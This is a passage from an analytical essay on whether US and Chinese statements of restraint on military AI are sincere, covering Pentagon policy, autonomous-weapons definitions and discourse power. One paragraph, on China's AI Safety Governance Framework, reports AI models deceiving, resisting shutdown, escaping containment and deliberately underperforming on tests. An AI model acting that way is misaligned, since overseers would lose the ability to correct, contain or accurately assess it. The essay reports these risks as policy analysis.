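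The controls do not contradict any American restraint statement, since none of those statements included a promise to sell chips. A government can restrict a rival's technology while trying to avoid accidents with it. Washington limited exports to the Soviet Union during the same decades in which it negotiated arms control with Moscow. In July 2023 the Center for a New American Security openly advised the United States both to limit China's AI development and to explore ways of managing crises with Beijing.

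The controls do undermine the broader suggestion that Washington wants both countries to benefit from AI. American officials justified the chip rules largely as a way to slow China's military modernisation. Beijing therefore had to believe that the United States wanted restraint from both armed forces while it used trade law against one of them. But American chip policy and military policy have not always been consistent with each other, which makes them harder to see as parts of a single plan. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, only weeks before the Pentagon adopted a faster AI strategy.

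### The Shanghai articles and nuclear weapons

The most detailed Chinese case comes from two articles in 国际展望, a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank attached to the city's government. Liu and Li (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, describe an American tradition of winning wars through technology and argue that AI is its latest form. In a passage on alliances, they treat the Political Declaration as part of an American effort to set standards with allies and hold discourse power. They also list the Pentagon's 2022 plan for "responsible AI" among the documents that advance the military use of AI. They have a point, because the plan was meant partly to give troops enough trust in AI to use it, though an American official might find the listing odd because the Pentagon presented the plan as a source of safeguards.

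In 2024, Liu and Li worried that American AI would work too well. They did not think American forces were careless, and they wrote that precision strikes could let the United States reach its military aims with almost no civilian deaths, a claim that is painful to read after Minab.

Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, make the more serious accusation that Washington is letting AI spread unchecked (放任) from conventional weapons into nuclear ones to preserve its hegemony. They look for AI at each stage of the military cycle of observing, judging, deciding and acting. For observation, they cite a 2018 news report about a secret American programme to predict missile launches. For decisions, they cite General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who expected AI to have an important role in the next nuclear command system. Their examples for action include the new B-21 bomber,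 which can carry nuclear weapons and may be able to fly without a crew.

Some of this evidence is thin. Ding and Jiang cite an upgrade to a system that transmits nuclear orders, but they describe the upgrade as modern data storage and memory, which is not AI. Their only claim about the bomber is that an uncrewed nuclear strike cannot be ruled out. Their examples make it plausible that American forces use or plan to use AI in intelligence, warning and planning for nuclear war, but do not show that a machine can order a launch.

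Ding and Jiang acknowledge that the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must confirm any decision to use nuclear weapons. They argue that the United States could keep this promise and still lose much of the control it was supposed to protect. In a crisis a commander may have only minutes, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University, working with the US military, has already cut one decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. People also tend to trust machines too much. Ding and Jiang cite operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that picked out targets in Gaza, who said they had little to do except approve its choices. An AI trained on the small amount of data relevant to nuclear decisions could misjudge an attack, or an enemy could feed it false signals, and the person in the loop would confirm the mistake.

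This is the best argument in either article, and it holds even if Washington is acting in good faith. The same thing could happen in any nuclear-armed state, including China, which has made the same promise about human control. The argument is a reason to think that the promise is too narrow, but it is not evidence that Washington has broken it, because keeping the launch decision in human hands does not exclude AI from warning systems.

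Ding and Jiang also fear for China's ability to retaliate. If AI helps American forces find Chinese missile launchers and submarines, and improves American missile defences, a first strike becomes more tempting. A promise about who gives the order to launch does not reduce that fear.

### Pentagon policy since 2025

Most of Ding and Jiang's evidence dates from before Trump's return to office in January 2025. American policy has since changed in ways that give the Chinese charge much more substance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on the terms that AI vendors must accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Three days later the Pentagon announced its Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, and Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". One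 of the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects", Agent Network, applies AI to planning campaigns and managing battles.

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum Biden had issued in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a change from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". EPIC, an American privacy group, was harsher, titling its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

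NSPM-11 also reopened Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) listed other safeguards in that version: the weapons must work as intended, stay within a set area, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and there appear to be no public reports of a new version by early December.

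An update would not necessarily weaken the rule. At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and mentioned lessons from Iran. Senator Joni Ernst worried that the Pentagon was joining AI targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive had anticipated, which is an argument for stricter or at least clearer rules. Gallego feared that the update would weaken them. NSPM-11 is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and he asked how a rewrite on such a short deadline would protect American troops and foreign civilians.

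The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. The administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

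Neither the Political Declaration nor the directive ever ruled out any weapon. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of the directive, Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). So neither the budget request nor the new command contradicts the Declaration, though cutting tests or senior reviews to save time would. Until a new directive replaces the 2023 text, the main American rules still match the Declaration's measures fairly well. In June 2026 Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, still credited the directive with turning restraint into an institutional rule, at least to some degree.

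The Declaration is an outdated guide to American priorities. In 2023 American officials presented careful procedures as something that set their country apart. Hegseth presents procedures mainly as obstacles, and in February 2026 the United States did not sign the REAIM declaration in A Coruña.

### The American replies

American commanders answer that people still make the decisions. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, they distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. The distinction is real, and there is no public evidence that American forces have abandoned it, but it is hard to apply at the pace of the Iran war. The directive requires only "appropriate" judgement, a standard that the International Committee of the Red Cross describes as flexible. The Pentagon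 could say that an officer who approves a target in seconds exercises judgement, just as one who studies it for an hour does. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. On that view, a person's final approval would not be enough to show that the system was under control.

The second American reply, that published rules can at least be checked, is stronger. Gallego could tell Hegseth which safeguards were at risk because the Pentagon had published them. Chinese critics also benefit, since Ding and Jiang build their case largely from American government documents and news reports, and the Fudan University study relies on Pentagon press releases, congressional testimony and Western reporting. But outsiders can check only what the rules require, not whether anyone follows them on a classified network. The Fudan analysts point out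 that even some members of Congress cannot get full technical details. The reply will also be much weaker if the Pentagon does not publish the new directive.

Americans also say that China discloses less about its own forces. This is true of procedures for military AI, and it distorts the comparison, because hypocrisy is much easier to prove against a government that publishes its rules and lets reporters question its officials. Ding and Jiang complain that American military AI is opaque, but their two reasons apply equally to the PLA: nobody can fully explain how the models reason, and inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles.

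But Chinese secrecy does not excuse an American breach, and it can be used to argue for dropping restraint altogether. In early 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly discussing AI tools that would search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking called this a response to China's "lack of guardrails". In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao Ning of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that the United States was the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Task & Purpose likewise writes that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing humans with AI, though China's official position is the reverse. Outsiders know too little about Chinese practice to be so confident, and an American officer who believes the claim will see little point in waiting for another round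 of tests.

### Insincerity or a change of government

Even if the new directive weakens the safeguards, or the Minab findings show that staff trusted AI too much, that would not show that the Biden administration was insincere when it issued the Political Declaration in 2023. The relevant evidence is from its own time in office, and it suggests a limited promise that the administration meant to keep. The administration kept its freedom to build any weapon it liked, but it had already applied similar rules to its own forces, and in its last months it added others on AI in national security. Trump's officials then publicly revoked or reopened several of these policies. They would have had less reason to do so if the rules had never constrained anyone, although new presidents also tend to cancel their predecessors' policies.

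This distinction may not matter much to Beijing. Chinese planners have to prepare for American forces over decades, and a sincere promise that lasts only until the next election gives them little protection. The American record is somewhat better than that. Directive 3000.09 dates from November 2012 and had outlasted three changes of president before Trump ordered the rewrite. Both pairs of Shanghai authors advised China to prepare for either outcome by continuing to talk to Washington while strengthening its own AI capabilities.

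## The American view that Chinese initiatives seek discourse power

American analysts make much the same complaint about Beijing that Zhu and Su made about Washington. They suspect that China publishes AI principles so that other governments will adopt its vocabulary, negotiate in forums where it has support, and see American policy as the problem. Some explain this as a pursuit of *huayuquan* ("discourse power"), the party's own term for a goal Xi Jinping has set publicly. The American charge therefore has better documentary support than most guesses about a rival's motives. But the documents are mostly about propaganda, the internet and technical standards, so analysts have to infer that the same goal lies behind China's statements about AI.

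### What the term means in Chinese

The Chinese term for discourse power, *huayuquan* (话语权), combines *huayu* (话语), meaning speech or discourse, with *quan* (权), which can be short for either of two words that sound alike, one meaning "right" (权利) and the other "power" (权力). Essayists in Chinese state media have discussed this ambiguity, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In 2017 Zhang Zhizhou, a professor in Beijing, argued in the Central Party School's newspaper that China already had the right to speak internationally and needed to strengthen its power. In 2010 Lu Wei, who later ran the country's internet regulator, had given a gentler definition of discourse power as the influence of a country's speech in the world, and wrote that China's role was to ensure that every country had it equally.

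Chinese academics seem to have begun using the term "discourse power" in the late 1990s, and its use grew quickly between 2004 and 2010. According to DigiChina's summary, the political scientist Wang Hung-jen surveyed their papers and found that the earlier ones often discussed China's entry into international society, while from about 2007 more of them dealt with soft power and the national image. Wang thought the writers wanted others to see China as the equal of the United States. The earliest official document DigiChina found using the term is from 2011, when the party's Central Committee listed discourse power as a way to promote Chinese culture abroad.

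The term "discourse power" reflects a grievance, summarised in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Discursive Power*, that the West's intellectual dominance lets it build its own values into the structure of international politics. When Xi first used the term in a speech, in 2013, he similarly complained that the major Western media controlled world opinion and that "the West is strong and we are weak". He also told propaganda officials to "tell China's story well". In 2016 he said that the contest between major countries over cybersecurity was partly a contest for discourse power. Chen writes in *Discourse Power*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political language, that the term now covers the party's wider goal of gaining more influence over economic and political agendas and over world opinion.

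In these sources, the grievance that the West has too much say is hard to separate from the ambition for China to have more. If the West does have too much say, a larger share for China is also a step towards equality, at least until China has more than its share. Lu's promise of equal discourse power and Zhang's call for more power could therefore support the same policy for many years.

Chinese officials have applied the idea to technology. In 2016 Wang Xiujun, then deputy director of the internet regulator, told a standards committee that "whoever sets standards has discourse power". In a white paper that year, the same agency said that innovation in data-centre equipment would increase China's discourse power in the industry. The word also has more modest uses. A project manager at an aircraft maintenance company told Xinhua in 2020 that he had earned *huayuquan* by inventing a method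 for renovating cabins. An analyst who finds the word in a Chinese document therefore has to work out which sense the writer meant.

DigiChina reports that Chinese writers on AI use "discourse power" when discussing international standards, in a sense that seems to combine being included in discussions with having the right to speak in them. The evidence on restraint statements is thinner. When Chinese officials admit to ambition in this field, they tend to use other words, such as the defence ministry's "strong Chinese voice" in 2023.

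### The American argument

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, has built an account of Chinese strategy around the term "discourse power". According to DFRLab's *Chinese discourse power* (2022), party leaders believe that the United States dominates the international system, and they take growing Western opposition as a sign that this system now threatens the party's security. In this account, they therefore want control over the global digital and information environment, and eventually an alternative order with China at its centre. *Chinese discourse power* (2023) defines the term as an ability to set agendas through narrative, to reshape governance, values and norms in ways that legitimise state power. DigiChina, using similar Chinese sources, concluded more cautiously that the term's meaning depends on the context and that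 readers may understand it in several senses at once.

Analysts who write about AI often make this argument without using the term "discourse power". Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes an effort to recast the world's "normative discourse" in line with Beijing's authoritarian interests. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the essay, though Basu is a doctoral researcher at Leiden University in the Netherlands. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the term "soft power" instead. Neither quotes a Chinese AI text that names discourse power as its aim. Their evidence concerns who would benefit if other countries accepted China's proposals.

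The argument starts with the wording of the Global AI Governance Initiative, whose complaints Huang traced to earlier Chinese statements. In November 2022 China submitted a paper on AI ethics in Geneva. Much of its language on fairness could have come from an American organisation, but China also used it to denounce "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". The following July, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was pursuing technological hegemony and building exclusive clubs. By October 2023, when Xi announced the Initiative two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit, these objections had become part of a set of principles. Besides complaining about monopolies and calling for equal rights, the Initiative objects to coercive measures and to drawing ideological lines, and it lists national sovereignty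 as a separate principle.

A government that endorses these principles has implicitly agreed that American chip controls are a flaw in global AI governance. It has also agreed that access to technology and accident prevention belong in the same negotiation. An American diplomat who wants to discuss accidents will then have to defend export controls first. This sets the agenda whether or not the government cares about Chinese ideology.

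In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China would set up. Basu sees these as a change in how China gains influence. It had previously done so by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and the technical standards that came with it. Now it was adding rules and institutions, along with practical benefits for developing countries, including workshops and AI cooperation centres.

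China has since made the offer more specific. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, reports that on 17 July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with regional organisations, including the African Union and the Arab League. The day before, twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Malaysia, had signed up as founding members of WAICO. The article calls China's efforts "largely self-serving" and warns that Beijing wants to catch up technically and export illiberal values.

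Training and equipment can give China influence in several ways. Officials who learn on Chinese systems get used to Chinese standards, and a country that has bought the systems will find it expensive to switch. Basu points out that a Chinese language model may also censor talk of protest wherever people use it. Basu also expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with its members before they meet at the UN. These are forecasts about a new organisation whose workings were still unclear when Basu wrote in May 2026.

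The last part of the argument concerns China's choice of the UN as its forum. China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, but in the UN General Assembly every state has one vote and developing countries are in the majority. Assembly rules are likely to respect sovereignty, since most governments do not want outside interference. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also co-chair a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that promotes AI assistance for poorer states. CSIS thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and build soft power. Basu goes further and writes that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN.

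Basu's claim about control is the weakest part of this view. The Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution by consensus, so the United States let it pass, and the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI the same year. Even CSIS says China's large investment in international standards bodies has had mixed results. Basu also reports that developing countries had not endorsed Beijing's AI diplomacy or backed its proposed institutions. That report is partly out of date because WAICO's 29 founders signed in July 2026, but they are still a small minority of the world's states. The Australian article, despite its alarmed tone, cites a treaty against weapons in outer space that China and Russia drafted in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few states supported it, even among those that wanted binding rules.

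There is good evidence that China would gain influence if its initiatives succeeded, and fairly good evidence that Beijing knows this. This evidence has little to do with armed forces, because the UN dialogue that CSIS describes and the Action Plan both leave out military AI. Analysts have mostly turned to the UN talks on autonomous weapons to judge what China means by restraint in war.

### China's support for a ban on using autonomous weapons

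On 13 April 2018, at a meeting in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, statements that week by China and three other countries brought the campaign's list of supporters of a ban to 26. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel explicitly rejected any new treaty. When the campaign asked the Chinese delegation for details, it said it supported a ban on use but not on development or production, and the campaign kept China on the list with an asterisk.

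Four days later Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, published the interpretation that many Americans still hold. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) pointed out that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force had released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were consistent, because China had proposed banning only the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Kania concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building them.

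The charge of ambiguity came from comparing Chinese texts. China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol. China's next paper, issued a few days before the April 2018 announcement, dropped that support and referred only to considering how general legal norms applied. The delegation then called for a ban. The April paper also defined the weapons under discussion by five characteristics, which China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats almost word for word as the marks of an "unacceptable" system.

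| Characteristic | What the definition requires | A weapon that falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload and means sufficient to kill | A scouting drone that passes targets to other weapons |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control at any point in the task | A drone that attacks alone after an operator has redirected it once |
| No termination | No way to stop the device once it has started | A drone with a recall signal |
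| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A drone with software that tries, even badly, to tell soldiers from civilians |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | A drone whose software stays fixed after training |

If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, a weapon that lacks any one of them is not banned. Many people would call a drone a killer robot if it flew to an area, looked for people with rifles, and chose and killed some of them without human approval. Under the Chinese definition, a working recall signal would be enough to exempt that drone, even if nobody ever used the signal. Kania made the same point about weapons with a failsafe, and about weapons that involve a little human input and can distinguish between targets.

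Few commanders would want the weapons left in this class, which would be impossible to stop, kill their own side as readily as the enemy, and behave in ways their makers had not foreseen. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a new treaty on these terms would ban very little that is now both legal and useful.

The PLA used a broader definition. Kania quotes a 2011 military dictionary that defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Chinese diplomats offered to ban weapons that kill regardless of target, which would exclude a typical AI weapon under the PLA's definition because it can distinguish targets. Kania warned that the dictionary was old, but took the difference as a sign that the diplomats and the armed forces might be thinking differently.

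It also matters that the ban covers only use. A state that may build and store a weapon can deploy it soon after deciding that an enemy has broken the rule, and nobody can catch it violating the ban in peacetime. Still, a ban of this kind is not underhand. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China cited as its model in 2016, prohibits the use and transfer of such lasers but not their development.

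Kania suggested two motives for the ambiguity. It could leave the PLA free to develop autonomous weapons while China appeared to side with the states that wanted a ban. It could also put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose militaries must pay more attention to public opinion. Kania linked this to what the PLA calls legal warfare, the use of law to restrict an opponent and claim the better legal case. Kania presented these ideas as questions for further study, not findings.

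Kania also gave reasons to believe part of what China said. The PLA is a party army with a highly centralised command, and it hesitates to let its own officers act independently, let alone machines. Kania therefore thought it unlikely to deploy fully autonomous killer robots, and expected it to care a good deal about keeping its weapons controllable. China had also sometimes accepted real limits in arms control treaties. Kania's later paper, *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), described significant Chinese investment in robotics and swarms. It found that the weapons advertised as autonomous had so far built on existing drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was hard to judge.

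The 2022 working paper is a little better than its critics acknowledge. Besides the ban, China proposed regulating "acceptable" weapons, which must always be under human control, let people suspend them at any time, and comply with the law on protecting civilians. It also asked countries for more self-restraint in research and development, which the 2018 offer had left out. China said it wanted a narrow definition because the technology has many civilian uses and talks that try to cover too much may produce nothing. However, each country would choose its own measures for the acceptable weapons based on its situation.

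The paper does not say how to classify a weapon that cannot be stopped but does not learn. Such a weapon lacks one of the five characteristics of an unacceptable system, but it also fails the test for an acceptable one because nobody could suspend it. The five characteristics could be read generously, as the clearest case for a ban with others to follow, or suspiciously, as a threshold for a ban that almost no weapon will meet. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), which Gerald Mako of Cambridge University wrote for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, takes the suspicious view. Mako found the same criteria in China's contributions through 2025, along with a promise to negotiate a binding instrument once "conditions are mature". By this, China means that states must first agree on definitions and scope. Because the talks proceed by consensus, any country can delay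 that agreement.

Chinese diplomats do not accept that their definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed members of the delegation for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates believed that rapid progress could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. If they were sincere, they wanted to prohibit something they expected an opponent to build. That would explain quite well why the definition requires full autonomy, but not why it also requires a weapon to be indiscriminate and impossible to stop.

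American policy makes the Chinese position hard to test. Even the narrow ban went further than anything Washington would accept in 2018. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the two countries were still weakening proposals for a treaty in November 2026, and that Russia finally refused to accept the word "negotiate". As long as others can be relied on to block a treaty, China can support one without restricting the PLA. This is a reason to doubt that its support is good evidence of sincerity, but the same doubt would apply equally to a sincere government.

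### Replies to the American view

The usual answer to the charge about discourse power is that every state tries to gain influence by writing rules. Basu concedes that China is acting like any leading power, and recalls that American diplomats shaped the rules of the internet to suit both democratic values and Western companies. The United States continues to do so with AI, and Wang Xiujun's remark about standards and discourse power would describe its policy as well as China's. According to CSIS, an order that Trump issued in July 2025 is meant to get other countries to adopt American AI technology, standards and governance models. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from the chips upwards.

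The comparison does not make the two kinds of influence equivalent. People who dislike censorship have good reason to care whether their country's standards come from a government that practises it. But they are objecting to the content of Chinese rules, so critics would need to show that a particular proposal includes censorship. The request that people always be able to suspend a weapon, for example, has no obvious connection with it.

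A proposal can also serve the country that makes it and still be useful to others. Huang thought the 2023 Initiative also helped China resist American chip controls, but still found serious material in it on testing, levels of risk and keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists. A country that needs engineers benefits from a training place even if the host offers it for selfish reasons. In the Australian article, Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says China promotes openness because it needs foreign chips, talent and research. This is probably true, and many of the countries China is addressing need the same things.

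In Basu's account, developing countries buy some Chinese products, attend some Chinese seminars, and stay open to offers from Europe and the United States. Many are willing to consider China's state-centred approach, but they also see value in human rights safeguards. This account is more respectful, and probably more accurate, than that of Western critics, who sometimes write as if those countries could not see what China was doing. The Australian article, for example, says that they "should not be fooled". Basu attributes the spread of internet controls largely to domestic politics in the countries that adopted them, which counts against the idea that China exports its system wholesale. At the UN, many governments stressed sovereignty over AI on their own behalf. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, asked the new dialogue to address gaps in infrastructure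 and skills.

The sharpest criticism of this view is that Washington complains about Chinese influence in forums it has chosen to leave. On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Security Council debated AI. Michael Kratsios, by then head of the White House's science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and dismissed concern about AI threatening human existence as an "ideological fixation". He had welcomed the OECD's AI principles in 2019. The United States was the only country to oppose the dialogue in this way, and it did not attend the launch.

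In the debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, criticised "unilateralism and protectionism" and condemned "high fences around a small yard", a play on the phrase American officials had used for their own export controls. He called for standards based on international consensus, which CSIS observes would dilute American influence. The speech probably gained more from Kratsios's refusal than from anything in the Action Plan, because no other large power was competing to be the UN's defender.

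American officials left because, according to their AI strategy of July 2025, many international efforts promote burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and China's influence over them is growing. The administration wanted to spread American standards by selling American systems instead of arguing about standards at the UN. This may work, since customers often adopt the standards of whatever they buy. But the same strategy also aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which is difficult in those the United States has left. Basu adds that Washington also cut the State Department's staff for this kind of diplomacy and withdrew from two international groups concerned with digital rights and skills. Some of the Chinese influence that American analysts measure in 2026 is therefore a result of American withdrawal.

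Neither these replies nor the American case settles whether China is sincere about restraint. Evidence that China seeks discourse power should change an analyst's estimate of whether its promise of human control is sincere only if sincere and insincere governments differ in how likely they are to seek such power. A government that meant to keep its weapons under human control would want other armies to do the same, because a limit that only one side observes is a handicap. It would look for allies, choose a friendly forum and take credit for the idea. An insincere government would do all this for the sake of its reputation, so proof that China seeks discourse power leaves the estimate roughly where it was.

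The five characteristics are more informative, since a government that intended to give up a wide range of autonomous weapons would have little reason to define them so narrowly. They suggest that China has promised little. It could want discourse power and keep building most kinds of autonomous weapons without breaking its promise never to use the few that meet its definition.

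## Analysts on both sides who take the other's statements seriously

A minority of analysts in each country think the other country's statements about AI at least partly express a real fear of the technology. Among American analysts, the most confident are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes superhuman AI could kill everyone and wants an international halt to its development. Other Americans favour talks with Beijing for reasons that do not depend on whether Chinese officials are sincere.

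### MIRI's collection of Chinese statements

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a short memo of quotations, first issued in April and revised in July and October. MIRI concludes that Beijing has regularly shown willingness to work with other countries on governing AI since at least 2017, and that the quotations demonstrate a desire to coordinate. The memo gives no argument for this beyond the quotations.

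The October version has thirteen entries. It opens with Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, where he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The second entry is Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI also includes the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risk that both governments signed. Several entries quote scientists, such as Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

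MIRI chose statements that call for cooperation or warn of serious danger, and it does not indicate how authoritative each one is. Zeng, who does not speak for the government, appears in four of the thirteen entries. Only two entries touch on weapons, and MIRI includes nothing from the PLA and no contrary statements. In his July 2023 speech to the Security Council, Ambassador Zhang Jun said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and he also complained about technological hegemony and exclusive clubs. He may well have meant both, but MIRI quotes only the remark about the stop button.

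MIRI's revisions made the memo more careful. The April version quoted The Economist, which read a party decision of July 2024 as Xi's clearest signal that he took "the doomers' concerns seriously", but MIRI had cut this passage by July. The decision was weak evidence, because the party had not specified which AI risks it meant, and its official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In July MIRI introduced Xi's sentence as a warning that AI "could escape human control", but by October it had cut this gloss and left Xi's own words.

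MIRI's best evidence is an entry it added in October on the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published this version in September 2026. It warned that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that this might outpace human control. It listed deception and disobedience among the risks, and covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately did badly on tests. A government that only wanted to look responsible could keep repeating "human control" and would have less reason to have its standards experts describe how models evade that control.

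### Engagement without trust

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, wants talks for a very different reason. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, she called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that she argued Americans learn from talks where China is going with AI, what has worked and what has failed. If Washington shut itself out, she said, it could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

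Chu's argument would hold even if every Chinese restraint statement were false. It depends only on Chinese officials revealing something useful when they talk, and an American who distrusted them would want that information even more. But Chu made the argument in public, and a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to say as little as possible, which would defeat the purpose of talking to them.

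In November 2025, Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) advised the Trump administration to work with Beijing on shared AI risks while still seeking military superiority. Their Breaking Defense article, *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, also recommended building on the Political Declaration and making allies' military AI compatible with America's. They thought China wanted to discuss AI partly because it had been too weak to help design the Cold War's nuclear arms control regimes and was now strong enough to take part from the start.

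Their main proposal was to build on the 2024 nuclear pledge. Trump and Xi could ask other nuclear powers to join it and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. Americans would not need to believe Xi, since the point of verification is to avoid relying on his word. The proposal does assume that China shares an interest in keeping machines from starting a nuclear war, but that is much safer than assuming China means everything it has said about AI.

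Zhu and Su could have cited the same article to support their charge about discourse power. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin describe a "race to set the rules" and look for leverage Washington can use over Beijing. They openly want influence, and they also want fewer accidents.

### Xiao Qian's reply to Melanie Sisson

The clearest examples on the Chinese side are participants in the Track II dialogue between CISS and Brookings. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams have compiled parallel glossaries so that each can understand what the other means. Four participants also published an exchange on how to decide which military AI risks to deal with first.

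Melanie Sisson of Brookings divided an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts it, an AI-enabled system acts, the action has effects, and the harmed state responds, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons of its own. Sisson suggested three ways to rank the possible causes: by risk, meaning probability multiplied by seriousness; by the number of foreseeable scenarios in which each could lead to a crisis; or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. She preferred none of them, and noted that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

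In a reply that CISS published on 18 November 2025, Xiao Qian called Sisson's work "admirable" and agreed that the two countries had a special responsibility to protect civilians from military AI, without suggesting that the concern was a cover for American interests. Xiao also praised the nuclear understanding between Xi and Biden as a precedent and thought a technical discussion like the one Sisson proposed was a good way to start talking.

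Xiao was much less generous about American policy. The reply describes a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself frighten the other. Its examples of American conduct are the ambition to win "the AI race", export controls, blacklists of Chinese firms and exclusive technology alliances, which China regards as containment. Xiao acknowledged that Chinese policies had alarmed Americans, but the reply cites only industrial and investment programmes. It does not mention the PLA's work on AI, which an American would rank among the most alarming.

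Xiao also misquoted Sisson. According to Xiao, she had touched on the security dilemma by observing that there was no "method for creating a hierarchy" of risks. But Sisson had written that cooperation depended on whether states could agree on such a method. Xiao, though a sympathetic reader, treated a technical difficulty as a symptom of the rivalry. The lack of reliable probabilities is mostly due to a shortage of data, and it would remain even if the two governments trusted each other completely.

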